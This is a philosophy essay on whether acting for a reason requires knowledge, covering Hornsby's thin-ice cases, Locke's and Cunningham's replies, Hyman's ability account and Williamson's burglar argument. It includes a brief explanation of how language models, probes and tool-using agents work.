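# Reasoned action and knowledge: whether an agent must know things, and whether AI systems do

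## What it means to understand behaviour as reasoned action

Reasoned action is behaviour that an observer can explain by citing the considerations the agent acted on, and not only its causes. Suppose someone crosses a road because the café is on the other side. The café's position explains the crossing by counting in favour of it for a person who wants coffee. Philosophers have mostly held that such explanations depend on what the agent believes and wants. Since the 1970s, several have argued that they also require knowledge. On the most ambitious version of that view, nobody could understand a system that knew nothing as acting for reasons, so whether AI systems know anything would bear directly on whether they act for reasons.

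"The bridge collapsed because it had a structural flaw" has the same grammar as the sentence about the café. Hornsby (2007), in *A Disjunctive Conception of Acting for Reasons*, uses such a case to distinguish a reason why something happens from a reason someone has to do something. The flaw was a reason only in the first sense. It makes no sense to ask whether it was a good enough reason for the bridge to fall, or whether the bridge should have reconsidered. Both questions make sense about the person crossing the road, who might have misjudged the traffic or forgotten that the café closes on Mondays.

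An explanation can mention a state of mind without presenting the behaviour as reasoned action. Hornsby's example is a man who blushes because he believes that a woman has noticed him. His belief explains the blush, but he had no reason to blush.

### Belief and desire

The usual theory of reasoned action goes back to a 1963 paper by the American philosopher Donald Davidson. On this theory, a reason is a pair of mental states: a desire and a belief. "Desire" is meant broadly, covering anything from a passing urge to a feeling of duty, and a belief is the agent's taking something to be so. If a walker crosses the road because she wants coffee and believes that crossing is a way to get some, the desire and belief together cause the crossing. Hornsby states the underlying principle this way: if X desires something and believes that doing a certain thing will help secure it, then X will do that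 thing. As she says, nobody accepts this without heavy qualification, because people have competing desires and often several ways of satisfying the same one. The principle still shows the general form of a belief-desire explanation.

Davidson argues that the pair *causes* the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates his argument with someone who has two reasons to hoover early in the morning: there will be no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. They may act on only one of these reasons, even though they have both. Davidson's answer to which one they acted on is that it was the one that caused the action.

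A great attraction of the theory is that it can explain actions based on mistaken beliefs. In another of Hornsby's examples, Ann tells Sam that she will meet him at a café on Beech Street, but she has misremembered where the café is. Sam sets off for Beech Street. "Because the café is there" cannot explain his walk, since the café is not there, but "because he believes that the café is there" can. An onlooker who didn't know where the café was could give the same explanation and be right either way. In the good case, the agent acts in the light of a fact, while in the bad case the agent only believes that there is such a fact. The agent has the belief in both cases, so it is natural to conclude that the belief explains the action in both. Magnus and Cohen (2003) report in *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation* that philosophers commonly think we may explain what people do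 by appealing to what they think or want, but not to what they know.

However, the belief that explains an action is usually not the consideration the agent acted on, and the case for knowledge starts from this difference. In Shakespeare's play, Othello kills Desdemona because he falsely believes that she has been unfaithful. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he deliberates about what Desdemona has done, not about what he himself believes. Sometimes an agent does act on the fact that he believes something. A man who believes that someone is constantly following him may go to a doctor because he has this belief and suspects paranoia. A woman with the same belief who calls the police does so for a different reason, that someone is following her. Hornsby, who discusses both cases, thinks the woman's is by far the more common kind. So people mostly act on the way the world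 is, or the way they take it to be. When the world really is that way, one can ask what relation to the fact an agent needs in order to act on it, such as believing it or knowing it.

### What knowledge requires

*The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the three conditions for knowledge that philosophers start from. To know something, a person must believe it, it must be true, and the person must be justified in believing it, which roughly means having adequate support from evidence. The truth condition is the least controversial. Nobody knows that 84 is a prime number, because it is not. Sports fans whose team comes back to win sometimes say they "knew" it would lose, but most philosophers treat this as exaggeration. The justification condition excludes lucky guesses. A man who convinces himself for no reason that a coin will land tails does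 not know that it will, even if it does.

These conditions are not sufficient for knowledge. Bertrand Russell described a person who looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. The person assumes the clock is working and forms a true belief about the time. Trusting a clock that has given no sign of trouble is reasonable, yet the person does not know what time it is. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) made the problem famous with two more elaborate cases. Philosophers now use the term "Gettier case" for any case in which a justified belief is true by luck and so is not knowledge.

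Many philosophers have looked for a further condition that would exclude the luck. An obvious proposal is that the belief must not rest on any falsehood, such as the assumption that the clock is working. The usual counterexample is a man in a park who sees what looks like a dog in a field. It is a perfect robot copy, but a real dog lies hidden a few feet away, so his belief that there is a dog in the field is true only by luck. Yet he arguably doesn't infer that belief from anything, so it doesn't rest on a falsehood. No analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance, and some philosophers doubt that there is one to find. Nearly everyone agrees, however, that a belief isn't knowledge if it is false or if it is true merely by luck.

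We can call a belief that amounts to knowledge a *knowledge-belief*. The term is not standard, but it distinguishes beliefs that are knowledge from beliefs that are false or only luckily right, which is the contrast that matters for explaining action. It also leaves open whether people can know things without believing them, because a knowledge-belief is a belief by definition. A few philosophers think they can, as when a quiz contestant thinks he is guessing but keeps getting the dates of English history right because he once learned them.

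### Three claims about knowledge and action

At least three different claims go under the heading that reasoned action needs knowledge.

- The local requirement: to act for the reason that p, an agent must know that p.
- The explanatory claim: what an agent knows sometimes explains its action better than what it believes, even when the belief is true.
- The global requirement: a system must know some things before any of its behaviour can count as reasoned action.

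Hornsby defends the local requirement partly with the case of a skater who avoids thin ice but whose belief that the ice is thin is true only by luck. Peter Unger, John Hyman, Timothy Williamson and John McDowell also hold versions of the requirement. They disagree about whether a falsehood can be someone's reason, so the safest formulation limits the requirement to reasons that are facts. It is then a condition for being in the good case and does not apply to Sam's walk to Beech Street.

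Williamson is also the main source of the explanatory claim, which is that states of knowing sometimes explain action better than the matching states of believing do. He puts it briefly in *Acting on knowledge-how* (Williamson 2022). Magnus and Cohen replied to an earlier version of the argument.

Fewer philosophers explicitly defend the global requirement, but Hornsby supplies a premise for it. She argues that explanations that cite beliefs make sense to us only because we already understand explanations that cite facts. Another argument for the requirement starts from interpretationism, the view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best make sense of its behaviour.

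Sam's case shows why it is a mistake to move from one of these claims to another. He falsely believes that the café is on Beech Street, so he does not know that it is there and cannot be acting in the light of that fact. But he knows that he agreed to meet Ann, he knows the way to Beech Street, and he knows that walking will get him there. He still has thousands of knowledge-beliefs, some of which guide every step of the trip. An example of someone acting sensibly on a false belief is therefore no evidence against the global requirement.

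Arguments for the local requirement do not establish the global one either. If the local requirement is true, any agent that acts for the reason that p, where p is a fact, knows that p, and so knows something. An agent whose beliefs are all false or luckily true would then never act in the light of a fact, but the local requirement allows that it might still act on its beliefs, as Sam does on this occasion. To reach the global requirement, one has to add that nothing can act on mere belief unless it sometimes acts on facts, or something equally strong. This is a substantial thesis and needs its own argument. Nor does the global requirement imply the local one, since a creature might need a large stock of knowledge before anyone could make sense of it, and yet on some occasion act in the light of a fact that it truly believed but did not know.

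The explanatory claim is weaker than either requirement in one respect, because it is a comparison. If knowledge sometimes gives a better explanation than belief, belief can still give a good one, and agents without knowledge might still be intelligible. The local requirement also does not guarantee the explanatory claim. Knowing that the café is over the road could be a condition of acting on that fact in roughly the way that being married is a condition of getting divorced, and being married is seldom the best explanation of why a couple divorced. Hornsby would want to say more about knowledge, since she treats it as a source of action and not only as a condition of it, but that is a further claim.

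Unlike the three claims, the rule that Hawthorne and Stanley defend in *Knowledge and Action* gives advice: you should use something as a reason for acting only if you know it to be so. In one of their examples, Hannah and Sarah are looking for a restaurant where they have a reservation. Hannah follows a hunch down a street on the left, which turns out to be the wrong street. Sarah can fairly object that Hannah should not have gone that way, since she did not know the restaurant was there. In another example, someone sells a lottery ticket for a cent, reasoning that it will lose. The ticket very probably will lose, but the seller does not know that it will, and the reasoning is absurd.

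The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* describes rules of this type as conditions on permissible action. A person can break such a rule, and Hawthorne and Stanley allow that some breaches are excusable. Hannah broke the rule when she walked down the wrong street, but she still acted for a reason in the sense in which Sam did, unlike a bridge that collapses. The rule would be pointless if people could not act on what they do not know. Someone could accept any or all of the three claims and still think the rule too strict, on the grounds that a well-supported belief is often good enough to act on. Hawthorne and Stanley mention separately that there is a good case for saying that a proposition is someone's reason only if the person knows it, which is close to the local requirement. Williamson likewise lists the rule separately from the explanatory connection between knowledge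 and action.

### Language models, probes and agents

The AI systems these claims might apply to are mostly language models and programs built around them. A language model is an artificial neural network, a program made up of layers of simple units with numerical weights on the connections between them. Engineers set these weights by training the model, rather than writing the rules it follows. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe two main stages of training in *The Philosophy of Language Models*.

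During pretraining, the network learns to predict text. It works with tokens, which are words or parts of words, and for each position in a passage it computes P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. After "To be or not to", it should give a high probability to "be". An algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce its prediction errors on a body of text and code that often runs to trillions of words. The trained network can then write by choosing a likely token, adding it to the passage and repeating the process. At this point it continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. To make it follow them more reliably, developers train it on examples of requests with good responses, then use people's rankings of its answers to favour ones that are helpful, honest and harmless. Many recent models also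 learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

The objective used to train such a system does not fully describe what the system does. Someone who concludes from this objective that the system only predicts text, and so cannot reason or know anything, commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. That conclusion also overlooks the system's further training. The failure of this argument is a reason to examine trained models, but it is not evidence that they know anything.

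Researchers can examine a model's internal activity as well as its output. The model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which its layers update according to the surrounding words. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from these activations. For example, they might want to find out whether the activations contain information about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. They run many sentences with known answers through the model, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to predict "singular" or "plural" from those numbers alone. If the probe then does well on new sentences, the information can be read from the activations at that layer.

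That result does not show that the model uses the information, which might sit in the activations without affecting what the model writes. Researchers test for use by altering the activations and checking whether the model's output changes. In experiments that Millière and Buckner describe, erasing the information about grammatical number made a model worse at matching verbs to their subjects, which is good evidence that the model had been relying on it.

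A language model puts out text, so it needs other software to do anything else. Developers connect it to tools such as search engines, databases and programs that run code, and people in the field call the combination an agent. The model writes a command, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result comes back as more text for the model to continue from. An agent asked to book a table might look up a café's opening hours, get back the answer that it closes on Mondays, and book for Tuesday. Its user will probably say that it chose Tuesday because the café closes on Mondays. That may be an explanation like the walker's, or it may be true only in the way the sentence about the bridge is true.

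## Whether acting on a fact requires knowing it

When the walker crosses the road because the café is on the other side, the fact that the café is there explains what she does. It could not explain her action if she had no idea where the café was, so she must stand in some relation to the fact before it can be her reason. According to the local requirement, she must know it. Drake (2017) says in *The (Ir)relevance of Truth to Rationality* that the mainstream view in the philosophy of action is less demanding and requires only a true belief. Most of the case for requiring more than true belief comes from one kind of example.

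### Reasons from facts and reasons from beliefs

Hornsby, who made the example well known, starts from two ordinary ways of saying what reason somebody had. She gives each a schema, in which φ stands for any action and p for any claim about the world:

- (F) A reason for X to φ was the fact that p.
- (B) X had a reason to φ: X believed that p.

An F-type reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone has noticed it. A B-type reason depends on what the person believes, and the belief may be false. If you believe that the dog needs a walk and set off with him for the common, you have a B-type reason to go. But if someone has just taken him round the park, there is no F-type reason to go. So when a belief supplies the reason, Hornsby says, we cannot infer from "she has a reason" that there is a reason which she has. This is why we can sensibly say that a man acted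 for a reason although there was no reason to do what he did.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the more usual contrast, between "normative" reasons, which count in favour of an action, and "motivating" reasons, for which someone acts. Hornsby thinks the label "normative" is misleading if it applies only to facts. When we explain Sam's walk to Beech Street by his false belief about the café, we still treat the walk as something he could be right or wrong to do, whereas we never treat a bridge's collapse that way.

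Each kind of reason has its own form of explanation. One is "X φ-d because p", and the other is "X φ-d because X believed that p". In both, "because" has to mean "for the reason that".

A natural way to connect them is to propose that someone acts because p whenever they act because they believe that p, and p is in fact a reason for them to act that way. Hornsby tests this on the example of Edna, who skates at the edge of a pond because the ice in the middle is thin. The first condition is that Edna acts on her belief that the ice is thin, which she might do even if it were thick. The second is that the thinness of the ice is a reason to keep to the edge, which would be so even if she had never thought about the ice. Meeting both conditions ensures that her belief matches the fact, but not that the fact had anything to do with what she did.

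### Edmund and the thin ice

Hornsby's counterexample to the proposal involves another skater, Edmund. A usually reliable friend wants to keep him away from the middle of the pond and tells him the ice there is thin, without having any view about whether it is. Cunningham (2018), in *Knowledgeably Responding to Reasons*, uses a version by Dustin Locke that differs only in detail. Edmund asks his mother whether the ice is thick enough for skating. She believes it is, but tells him it is too thin in order to trick him. The ice happens to be too thin, and Edmund believes her and stays off it.

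Edmund's belief is true, and he has good grounds for it, since his mother is normally reliable. The belief explains why he stays off the ice, and the thinness of the ice is an excellent reason to do so. So he meets both conditions of the proposal. Yet it seems wrong to say that he stays off because the ice is too thin. If it had been a foot thick, his mother would have told him the same thing and he would still have stayed off. This is a Gettier case, so Edmund does not know that the ice is too thin.

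Hornsby concludes that what Edmund lacks is knowledge. Cunningham states the resulting thesis, which is the local requirement, like this:

> Necessarily, if S φs because p then S knows that p.

One example cannot prove a claim about every possible action, and Cunningham presents the argument as an inference to the best explanation. The argument starts from the verdict that when Edmund stays off the ice, he is not acting on the fact that it is too thin. We then need to explain that verdict. Edmund acts on a true belief for which he has good grounds, but he lacks knowledge. If acting on a fact requires knowing it, we should expect the verdict. That gives us some reason to accept the requirement, provided that no weaker condition would explain the verdict equally well.

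Other defenders argue similarly. According to Cunningham, Unger uses a case about rainfall, Hyman uses one about tennis, and McDowell borrows Hornsby's skater case. These cases share a structure, so an objection to one is likely to apply to the rest, and the defenders' agreement adds less support than it might seem to.

McDowell also gives a reason why knowledge should matter, in a passage that Drake quotes. He points out that someone can correctly believe that p even though the truth of p is only a "happy accident" in relation to her grasp of the situation. He thinks we can say that the fact itself rationally influences what she does only if it is no accident that she is right. Hooker (2013), in the *Introduction* to the volume that contains McDowell's paper, describes this as a claim about the ideal of practical rationality, namely that the ideal agent acts in the light of a fact that she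 knows.

Hornsby puts her own conclusion as a disjunction. If X acts because X believes that p, then either X acts because X knows that p, and so acts because p, or X acts because X merely believes that p. This removes a puzzle about the two kinds of reason. It might have seemed that Edna has twice the reason to keep to the edge, once because the ice is thin and again because she believes it is. On Hornsby's account, the explanation from belief only leaves open which sort of case she is in. (Hornsby also thinks that we understand the bad cases through the good ones, which is a separate claim and matters more to the global requirement.)

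### A real mother among impostors

The main objection to this argument uses a different kind of Gettier case. In the best-known example, a man drives through countryside full of fake barns, which are just facades that look real from the road. He happens to look at the only real barn in the area and believes that it is a barn. The barn causes his belief in the ordinary way, but many philosophers deny that he knows this, because he could so easily have been looking at a fake.

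Locke (2015), in *Knowledge, Explanation, and Motivating Reasons*, argues against the knowledge requirement with a case in which Edmund has the same problem as the driver. Aliens who look exactly like Edmund's mother have invaded the house, and any of them would have told him that the ice was safe. By chance he asks his real mother, who inspected the ice that morning and found it too thin. She tells him so, and he stays off it.

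Locke thinks Edmund now does stay off because the ice is too thin, although he still does not know that it is. Hughes (2014), in *Is Knowledge the Ability to ϕ for the Reason That P?*, makes the same kind of objection to Hyman. If they are right about such cases, the local requirement is false.

The objection also weakens the argument from the original case, because Locke can explain what went wrong there differently. In Cunningham's wording, he requires that S's belief that p "is explained by the fact that p". The fact can explain the belief partly and indirectly, so someone who remembers it, or hears it from a person who knows, can satisfy the condition. In the original case, the thinness of the ice played no part in what led Edmund's mother to say what she did. In the case with the impostors, it led to her finding, and so to her report and Edmund's belief. Locke's condition therefore yields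 the verdicts in both cases, while the knowledge requirement yields only the first.

A defender of the knowledge requirement could reply that Edmund does know about the ice, despite the impostors. Cunningham has some sympathy with this reply but does not rely on it, since many philosophers would reject it. The reply would follow from explanationism, which Davies (2025), in *Consequences of Explanationism*, describes as the view that a person knows a fact if and only if the fact explains why they believe it. If explanationism were true, Locke's condition and the knowledge requirement would be equivalent. But Davies questions whether such an explanation is sufficient for knowledge and argues that it is not necessary, so a defender who relied on explanationism would have to defend that theory too.

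### Cunningham's three replies

Cunningham grants that Edmund does not know and defends the requirement anyway.

The first reply is that Locke's verdict is less intuitive than he thinks. Cunningham points out that a fact can cause someone to do something, and the person can regard that fact as a good reason for doing it, without it being the reason for which they do it. Suppose someone's friends invite her to climb a cliff, but at the bottom she becomes so nervous that she refuses. She would agree that feeling nervous is a perfectly good reason to refuse, but her nerves made her refuse before any such thought could influence her. Cunningham suggests that this possibility makes it unclear whether Edmund is acting on the fact about the ice or the fact is merely causing his behavior.

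This comparison isn't very convincing. The climber's nerves bypass her judgement about what to do. The thinness of the ice affects Edmund through his mother's inspection, her honest report and his belief, and he stays off because of what he believes, as Cunningham accepts. So if Edmund's case lacks something, it isn't what the climber's case lacks. But the reply is only that the verdict is less than obvious, and that may be right.

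Cunningham's second reply begins with the claim that acting on a fact must exclude at least some kinds of luck, since someone who believes that p out of wishful thinking, and turns out to be right, does not act because p. Cunningham then describes a party at which Gordon wants a gin and tonic. About a dozen glasses stand on the bar, but only one holds gin and tonic, and the others hold a mixture that looks just like it. Gordon happens to take the real one and drinks. He could easily have reasoned in the same way about one of the fakes, and he cannot tell the real drink from the others. Cunningham takes both points as evidence that Gordon's action fits the facts by accident. If so, Edmund's action among the impostors also fits the facts by accident.

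Locke faces a challenge too, because philosophers cite these same two points when they deny that Gordon knows what is in his glass. If Locke says the points make no difference to whether Gordon acts on the fact, he needs to explain why they make a difference to whether Gordon knows it.

He could try to explain this by saying that knowledge depends on how a person would have fared in similar situations, while an explanation of an action depends on what actually happened. Suppose that all but one of the light switches in a house are dead, and a visitor happens to press the one that works. The light comes on because she pressed the switch. She was lucky, but the dead switches do not affect the connection between hers and the light. The fake drinks might likewise undermine Gordon's knowledge without changing why he drank. A defender of the requirement can answer that acting for a reason is more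 than being caused to act, as the climber shows, and may be compatible with less luck than turning on a light is. Cunningham admits in a note that we have no determinate intuition about Gordon. The second reply therefore casts doubt on Locke's verdict but does not refute it.

The third reply offers three counterexamples to Locke's own condition. Billy takes the bus to Main Street because all the coffee houses in town are there. He knows this because he has seen plenty of them on Main Street and none elsewhere, and it is hard to see how the general fact could explain his belief. Later he packs a suitcase because he has a flight tomorrow. He believes this because he remembers booking it, so a past event explains his belief, not tomorrow's flight. On the way to the airport he sees dark clouds and wonders about delays, because there will probably be a storm. The clouds, not the probability of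 a storm, explain his belief that one is likely. In each case Billy seems to act on a fact that he knows, but Locke's condition implies that he does not act on it.

Locke could say that nobody ever acts on general facts, facts about the future or facts about probability, but that would be drastic. It would be better to loosen the condition. We could require only that a belief have its source in facts that make it probable. Billy's beliefs all meet this condition, but so does Edmund's in the original case, because the word of a normally reliable mother makes it probable that the ice is thin. Alternatively, we could allow someone to infer that p from other beliefs, as long as the corresponding facts explain those other beliefs. Then Edmund could infer that the ice is thin from his belief that his mother said so, since the fact that she said so explains that belief. Both changes give up the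 original verdict about Edmund, which Locke wanted to keep.

Locke has a more promising repair of his own. He describes Tom, who lives in a windowless flat, sees that his clock reads eight and gets up believing that the sun is up. Locke's main response is to deny that Tom gets up because the sun is up. But he also offers a way to allow it. A belief could qualify if the person has correctly reconstructed the chain of explanation that links the fact to something he perceives or remembers. Cunningham concedes that this may deal with Billy's case. It also seems to exclude Edmund in the original case, who is mistaken about why his mother said what she did. Cunningham objects that it would include Gordon, who could correctly reason that his glass looks as if it holds gin and tonic because it does.

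But this objection cannot be used here, because the third reply is supposed to work even if we grant Locke that Edmund, among the impostors, acts on the fact. Cunningham has already said that there is no relevant difference between Edmund and Gordon, so anyone who grants the point about Edmund should grant it about Gordon too. Gordon is then no problem for the repaired condition. The counterexamples refute Locke's condition as he first states it, but the repaired version survives them unless the argument about luck succeeds.

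Finally, Cunningham offers an explanation of why Locke's verdict might seem right even if it is wrong. The thinness of the ice causes Edmund to stay off it, and his belief that it is thin gives him a reason to. People might conflate these two truths and conclude that the thinness was his reason. That could be what happens, but it counts against the verdict only if we already have good grounds for the knowledge requirement, and those grounds are in dispute. Edmund's original case is good evidence that acting on a fact requires more than a justified true belief, but it does not establish that knowledge is what's required.

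### Acting for a reason that is false

The dispute so far rests on the assumption that one can act because p only if p is true. In *Acting in ignorance*, Dancy (2011) argues that a falsehood can be the reason for which someone acts. On this view, Sam's reason for walking to Beech Street is that the café is there, although it isn't. Nobody can know a falsehood, so if Dancy is right, acting for a reason does not always require knowing it.

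The view fits ordinary talk better than one might expect. Drake mentions that his wife once went to a shop for a particular ice cream and found that the shop did not have it. It is natural to say that she went there for the reason that the shop had it.

Critics object that a falsehood cannot explain anything. In Drake's example, a flying baseball cannot explain a broken window if there was no flying baseball. If reasons explain actions, and only facts can explain anything, then reasons must be facts. Drake answers that something can contribute to an explanation without itself being one. Constantine Sandis argues similarly in an essay that Hooker summarises, giving up the idea that a person's reasons explain what the person does. On his view, if a man joins an investment club to increase his pension, the explanation is the whole statement that this was his reason for joining. That statement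 can be true even if the club loses all his money.

Alvarez (2018), in *Reasons for action, acting for reasons, and rationality*, keeps the claim that reasons are facts by separating what motivates an action from what explains it. Ada goes into college on a Saturday because there is an important lecture. The lecture motivates her. The fact that she knows about it can also explain why she goes, but it does not motivate her. Similarly, Othello's false belief that Desdemona is unfaithful explains his action, but her infidelity cannot have been his reason, because it never took place and Alvarez holds that someone's reason is that p only if p is true.

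Defenders of the local requirement don't need to settle this argument, because even if people sometimes act for false reasons, it could still be true that they must know a fact to act on it. Drake rejects this narrower claim too. In one of his cases, a judge decides out of prejudice, against the evidence, that the defendant is guilty, and sentences him to two years in prison. "He did it" seems to be the correct answer if someone asks for the judge's reason, although the judge has no good grounds for believing it. Drake thinks better evidence would not change what the judge's reason was.

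Drake also accuses Hornsby of begging the question. If "because" has its everyday meaning, a person can do something because of a fact he doesn't know. Edmund might keep to the edge of the pond because he deeply fears drowning, even if he has repressed all awareness of the fear. If "because" means "for the reason that", then anyone who says that Edmund doesn't know the ice is thin, and so cannot stay off it because it is thin, is only restating the local requirement.

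This would be a good objection to an argument that inferred directly from Edmund's lack of knowledge that he does not act on the fact. The inference to the best explanation does not assume the requirement, because it starts from a verdict about Edmund that many people reach before they have any theory. But Drake does not accept the verdict. He asks what the difference could be between responding to the consideration that the ice is thin, when that is a fact, and responding to "the fact itself". Edmund has the same thing in mind either way and does the same thing in response.

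The cases differ, though, in how the fact and the response are connected. In the original case, Edmund would have stayed off the ice even if it had been thick. If his mother had checked the ice and reported honestly, he would have skated if it was thick and stayed off if it was thin. To predict his behaviour from the state of the pond, one would need to know which situation he was in. This difference helps explain what it means to act in the light of a fact, and gives a reason to think that acting on a lucky true belief falls short of it. Yet it does little to show that knowledge is necessary, because in the impostor case Edmund would also have gone skating if the ice had been thick, so long as he had still asked his real mother.

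In *On Knowing One's Reason*, Dancy answers Unger, Hornsby and Hyman, whose work suggests that his earlier book *Practical Reality* paid too little attention to the difference between acting in the light of knowledge and acting on mere belief. He accepts some changes to his views.

### Hyman on knowledge as an ability

Hyman (2011), in *Acting for reasons*, replies to Dancy by distinguishing two ideas of a reason. A reason can be a premise or assumption from which someone's deliberation or action proceeds. Hyman says that in this sense one can act for the reason that p even if p is false, and even without believing it. This might be illustrated by Drake's case of Chris, who waits outside his hotel because his friend Larry is coming to pick him up, though Larry has let him down so often that Chris no longer believes he will come. (Drake would rather say that Chris's reason is that Larry might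 come, or that Larry said he would.) A reason can also be a fact that guides someone, and Hyman holds that a fact cannot guide a person who does not know it.

If the distinction is sound, Dancy and Hyman can both be right, because Dancy's false reasons are premises and the local requirement applies to guidance. They would still disagree about whether a theory of action has to recognise guidance by facts as a separate phenomenon. The two versions of the thin-ice story suggest that it does.

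Hyman builds a theory of knowledge on the second idea. He starts from what knowledge allows a person to do, whereas most philosophers have tried to say what must be added to a true belief to make it knowledge. In the formula that Hughes attributes to him, S knows that p if and only if S can φ for the reason that p, where φ can be a thought or a feeling as well as an action. The walker who knows that the café is over the road can cross the road because the café is there, direct a stranger to it, or be glad that it is so close. She need not do any of these things to know where it is, since the formula requires only the ability.

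The local requirement follows from this formula, because anyone who acts for the reason that p is able to do so. But the formula gives the requirement no independent support, since a person who thinks that Edmund acts on the fact in the impostor case without knowing it will reject both. Hughes argues in this way that someone whose belief is caused by the fact can act on the fact without knowing it, so knowledge cannot be the same thing as this ability.

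Even Hornsby, who calls Hyman's formula true and important in *Knowledge and Abilities in Action*, doubts that it shows knowledge to be an ability. Sometimes a person is able to do something only in the sense that it is possible for her to do it. Someone who hits the bullseye with the first dart she ever throws was able to hit it in that sense, but she probably lacked the ability to hit bullseyes. Hornsby thinks the "can" in Hyman's formula may not stand for a real ability either.

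### What becomes of knowledge-beliefs

Hyman's theory conflicts with the idea of a knowledge-belief, because it treats knowledge as an ability, and an ability is not a kind of belief. Antognazza (2020), in *The Distinction in Kind between Knowledge and Belief*, quotes his definition of belief, which reverses the usual order by explaining belief in terms of knowledge. To believe that p is to be disposed to act, think or feel as one normally would if one knew that p. Sam believes that the café is on Beech Street because he is disposed to behave as he would if he knew it was there.

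On this theory no belief, however well supported, is strictly a piece of knowledge. But a person who knows something will usually also have the matching disposition, and so will believe it. We can still speak of knowledge-beliefs if we mean beliefs whose owner also knows the thing in question. This meaning is enough for the thin-ice cases, since everyone who argues about Edmund agrees that he believes the ice is too thin. It also fits Williamson's theory. He denies that we can analyse knowledge as belief plus something else, but he thinks that whoever knows something believes it.

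Other theories are harder to reconcile with it. Campbell, in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, builds on Hyman's account and suggests that knowledge comes in two forms. Ordinary knowledge of the world involves belief, while a person's knowledge of what she is intentionally doing involves an intention instead. Someone making an omelette would then know that she is making one, but her knowledge would not be a knowledge-belief. Antognazza goes further and argues that nobody can know and believe the same thing at the same time and in the same respect. She finds this view in Aquinas, who says that we see what we know and do not see what we believe. If she is right, there are no knowledge-beliefs.

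The local requirement does not depend on which of these theories is correct, because it requires knowledge without specifying what knowledge consists of. Hornsby words her disjunction to avoid committing herself to the claim that knowing requires believing, which she says there are reasons to doubt. The theory does affect how one would find out whether an agent meets the requirement. On the usual theory, one would look for a belief, then ask whether it is true and whether it is true by luck. On Hyman's, one would ask what the agent can do in light of the fact.

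## Whether knowledge explains action better than true belief

Even if the walker knows that the café is over the road, her belief alone might fully explain why she sets off. The American philosopher Stephen Stich took this view in 1978, writing that what knowledge adds to belief does not matter to psychology. As Gibbons explains in *Knowledge in Action* (2001), Stich thinks that psychological explanations can cite only features that a person would share with a replica, meaning something with exactly the same internal physical properties at that moment. If the café had burned down an hour ago, the walker would no longer know that it was there, but nothing inside her would be different and she would set off in the same way.

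Magnus and Cohen connect this restriction with a common idea about causes. When one billiard ball hits another, the result depends on what the balls are like where they meet, and a brain's effects on a body should likewise depend on what the brain is like. But knowledge requires truth, and a belief's truth usually depends on things outside the head.

The same reasoning also threatens explanations that cite belief. *From the agent's point of view* (Phillips 2021) uses the standard example of Jerry, who lives on Earth, and his exact duplicate Gerry, who lives on a planet where a different liquid that looks just like water takes its place. Many philosophers hold that Jerry has beliefs about water while Gerry has beliefs about the other liquid, so what people believe also depends partly on their surroundings. A common defence is that a representation in Jerry's head causes his actions, and that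 it is a belief about water because of its connection with water. Magnus and Cohen accept this defence. On this view, an explanation that cites knowledge is at best a wordier version of one that cites belief.

### The burglar who stays all night

Timothy Williamson's main example against this view is a burglar who spends all night ransacking a house, although the longer he stays, the more likely he is to be caught. Williamson suggests that he stayed so long because he knew, when he entered, that there was a diamond in the house. Logins quotes the case in full in *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors*.

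Williamson thinks it would be a worse explanation to say that he truly believed there was a diamond in the house. He might have believed this only because someone told him there was a diamond under the bed, when the only diamond was in a drawer. He would then probably look under the bed, find nothing, decide there was no diamond and leave. If he knew there was a diamond in the house, this could not be his situation, assuming that knowledge cannot rest on a falsehood. So the long search is more likely given that he knew than given only that he believed truly.

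In Williamson's other well-known example, a visitor knocks on your door while you keep quiet inside. If he knows you are in, he will probably go on believing it when nobody answers, and take offence. If he only believes it and happens to be right, he is more likely to decide you are out.

In both examples, knowledge predicts what someone will do because it is harder to lose than a belief that is true by luck. Williamson's reason is that when a belief is true by luck, something is usually wrong with the person's grounds or circumstances, which the person may discover. He thinks knowledge can still be lost, and he doesn't mean that people who know things are more stubborn or feel more certain, since someone can know something and be quite willing to reconsider it.

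Williamson uses another burglar example to argue against replacing "knew" with a more careful description, such as "believed truly, and not because of any falsehood". This burglar relies on no falsehood, but the house contains misleading evidence that stops him from knowing, such as a letter that wrongly says the owner has sold the diamond. If he finds the letter, he will leave. Williamson expects the same method to work against any other description that doesn't fit all and only cases of knowledge. There should be a case that fits the description but isn't knowledge, or the reverse, and a version of that case in which the difference affects what the person does.

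### A worked example

Invented numbers make the argument easier to check. Suppose 300 burglars each enter a house, truly believing that there is a diamond in it. Of these, 200 know that there is, and 100 believe it only because of a false tip about the bed. Of the burglars who know, 90% keep their belief all night, but only 30% of those with the false tip do. Any burglar who loses the belief goes home. Of those who keep it, 90% search until morning and the rest are scared off.

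| Burglars | Number | Keep the belief | Search all night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who know | 200 | 180 | 162 (81%) |
| Those with the false tip | 100 | 30 | 27 (27%) |
| All who believe truly | 300 | 210 | 189 (63%) |

Someone who learns only that a burglar has a true belief should put the chance that he searches all night at 63%. Learning that the belief is knowledge raises the chance to 81%. Williamson's argument requires this difference. The example assumes that burglars who keep the belief behave alike whether or not they know, as Magnus and Cohen also assume about the visitor at the door.

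However, the two groups also differ in their beliefs about where to look. Those with the tip believe that the diamond is under the bed, whereas those who know there is a diamond cannot also know where it is, or they would find it in minutes and leave. This difference in belief explains part of the gap between 81% and 27%.

Suppose the burglar with the false tip also believes that the owner often moves the diamond, so he would learn little from finding nothing under the bed. If 80% of burglars like him keep their belief, 72% will search all night, and the gap between them and those who know shrinks from 54 percentage points to 9.

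Another burglar might have read an insurance list that mentions a diamond in the house. The owner has since sold that diamond and inherited another, and the papers for both are at the bank. The burglar's belief that there is a diamond in the house is true by luck, but nothing there is likely to make him doubt it. If 90% of burglars like him keep the belief, 81% will stay all night, the same share as among those who know. Burglars who know could even be less likely to stay. If they were more timid and half lost confidence on finding an empty safe, only 45% would stay until morning.

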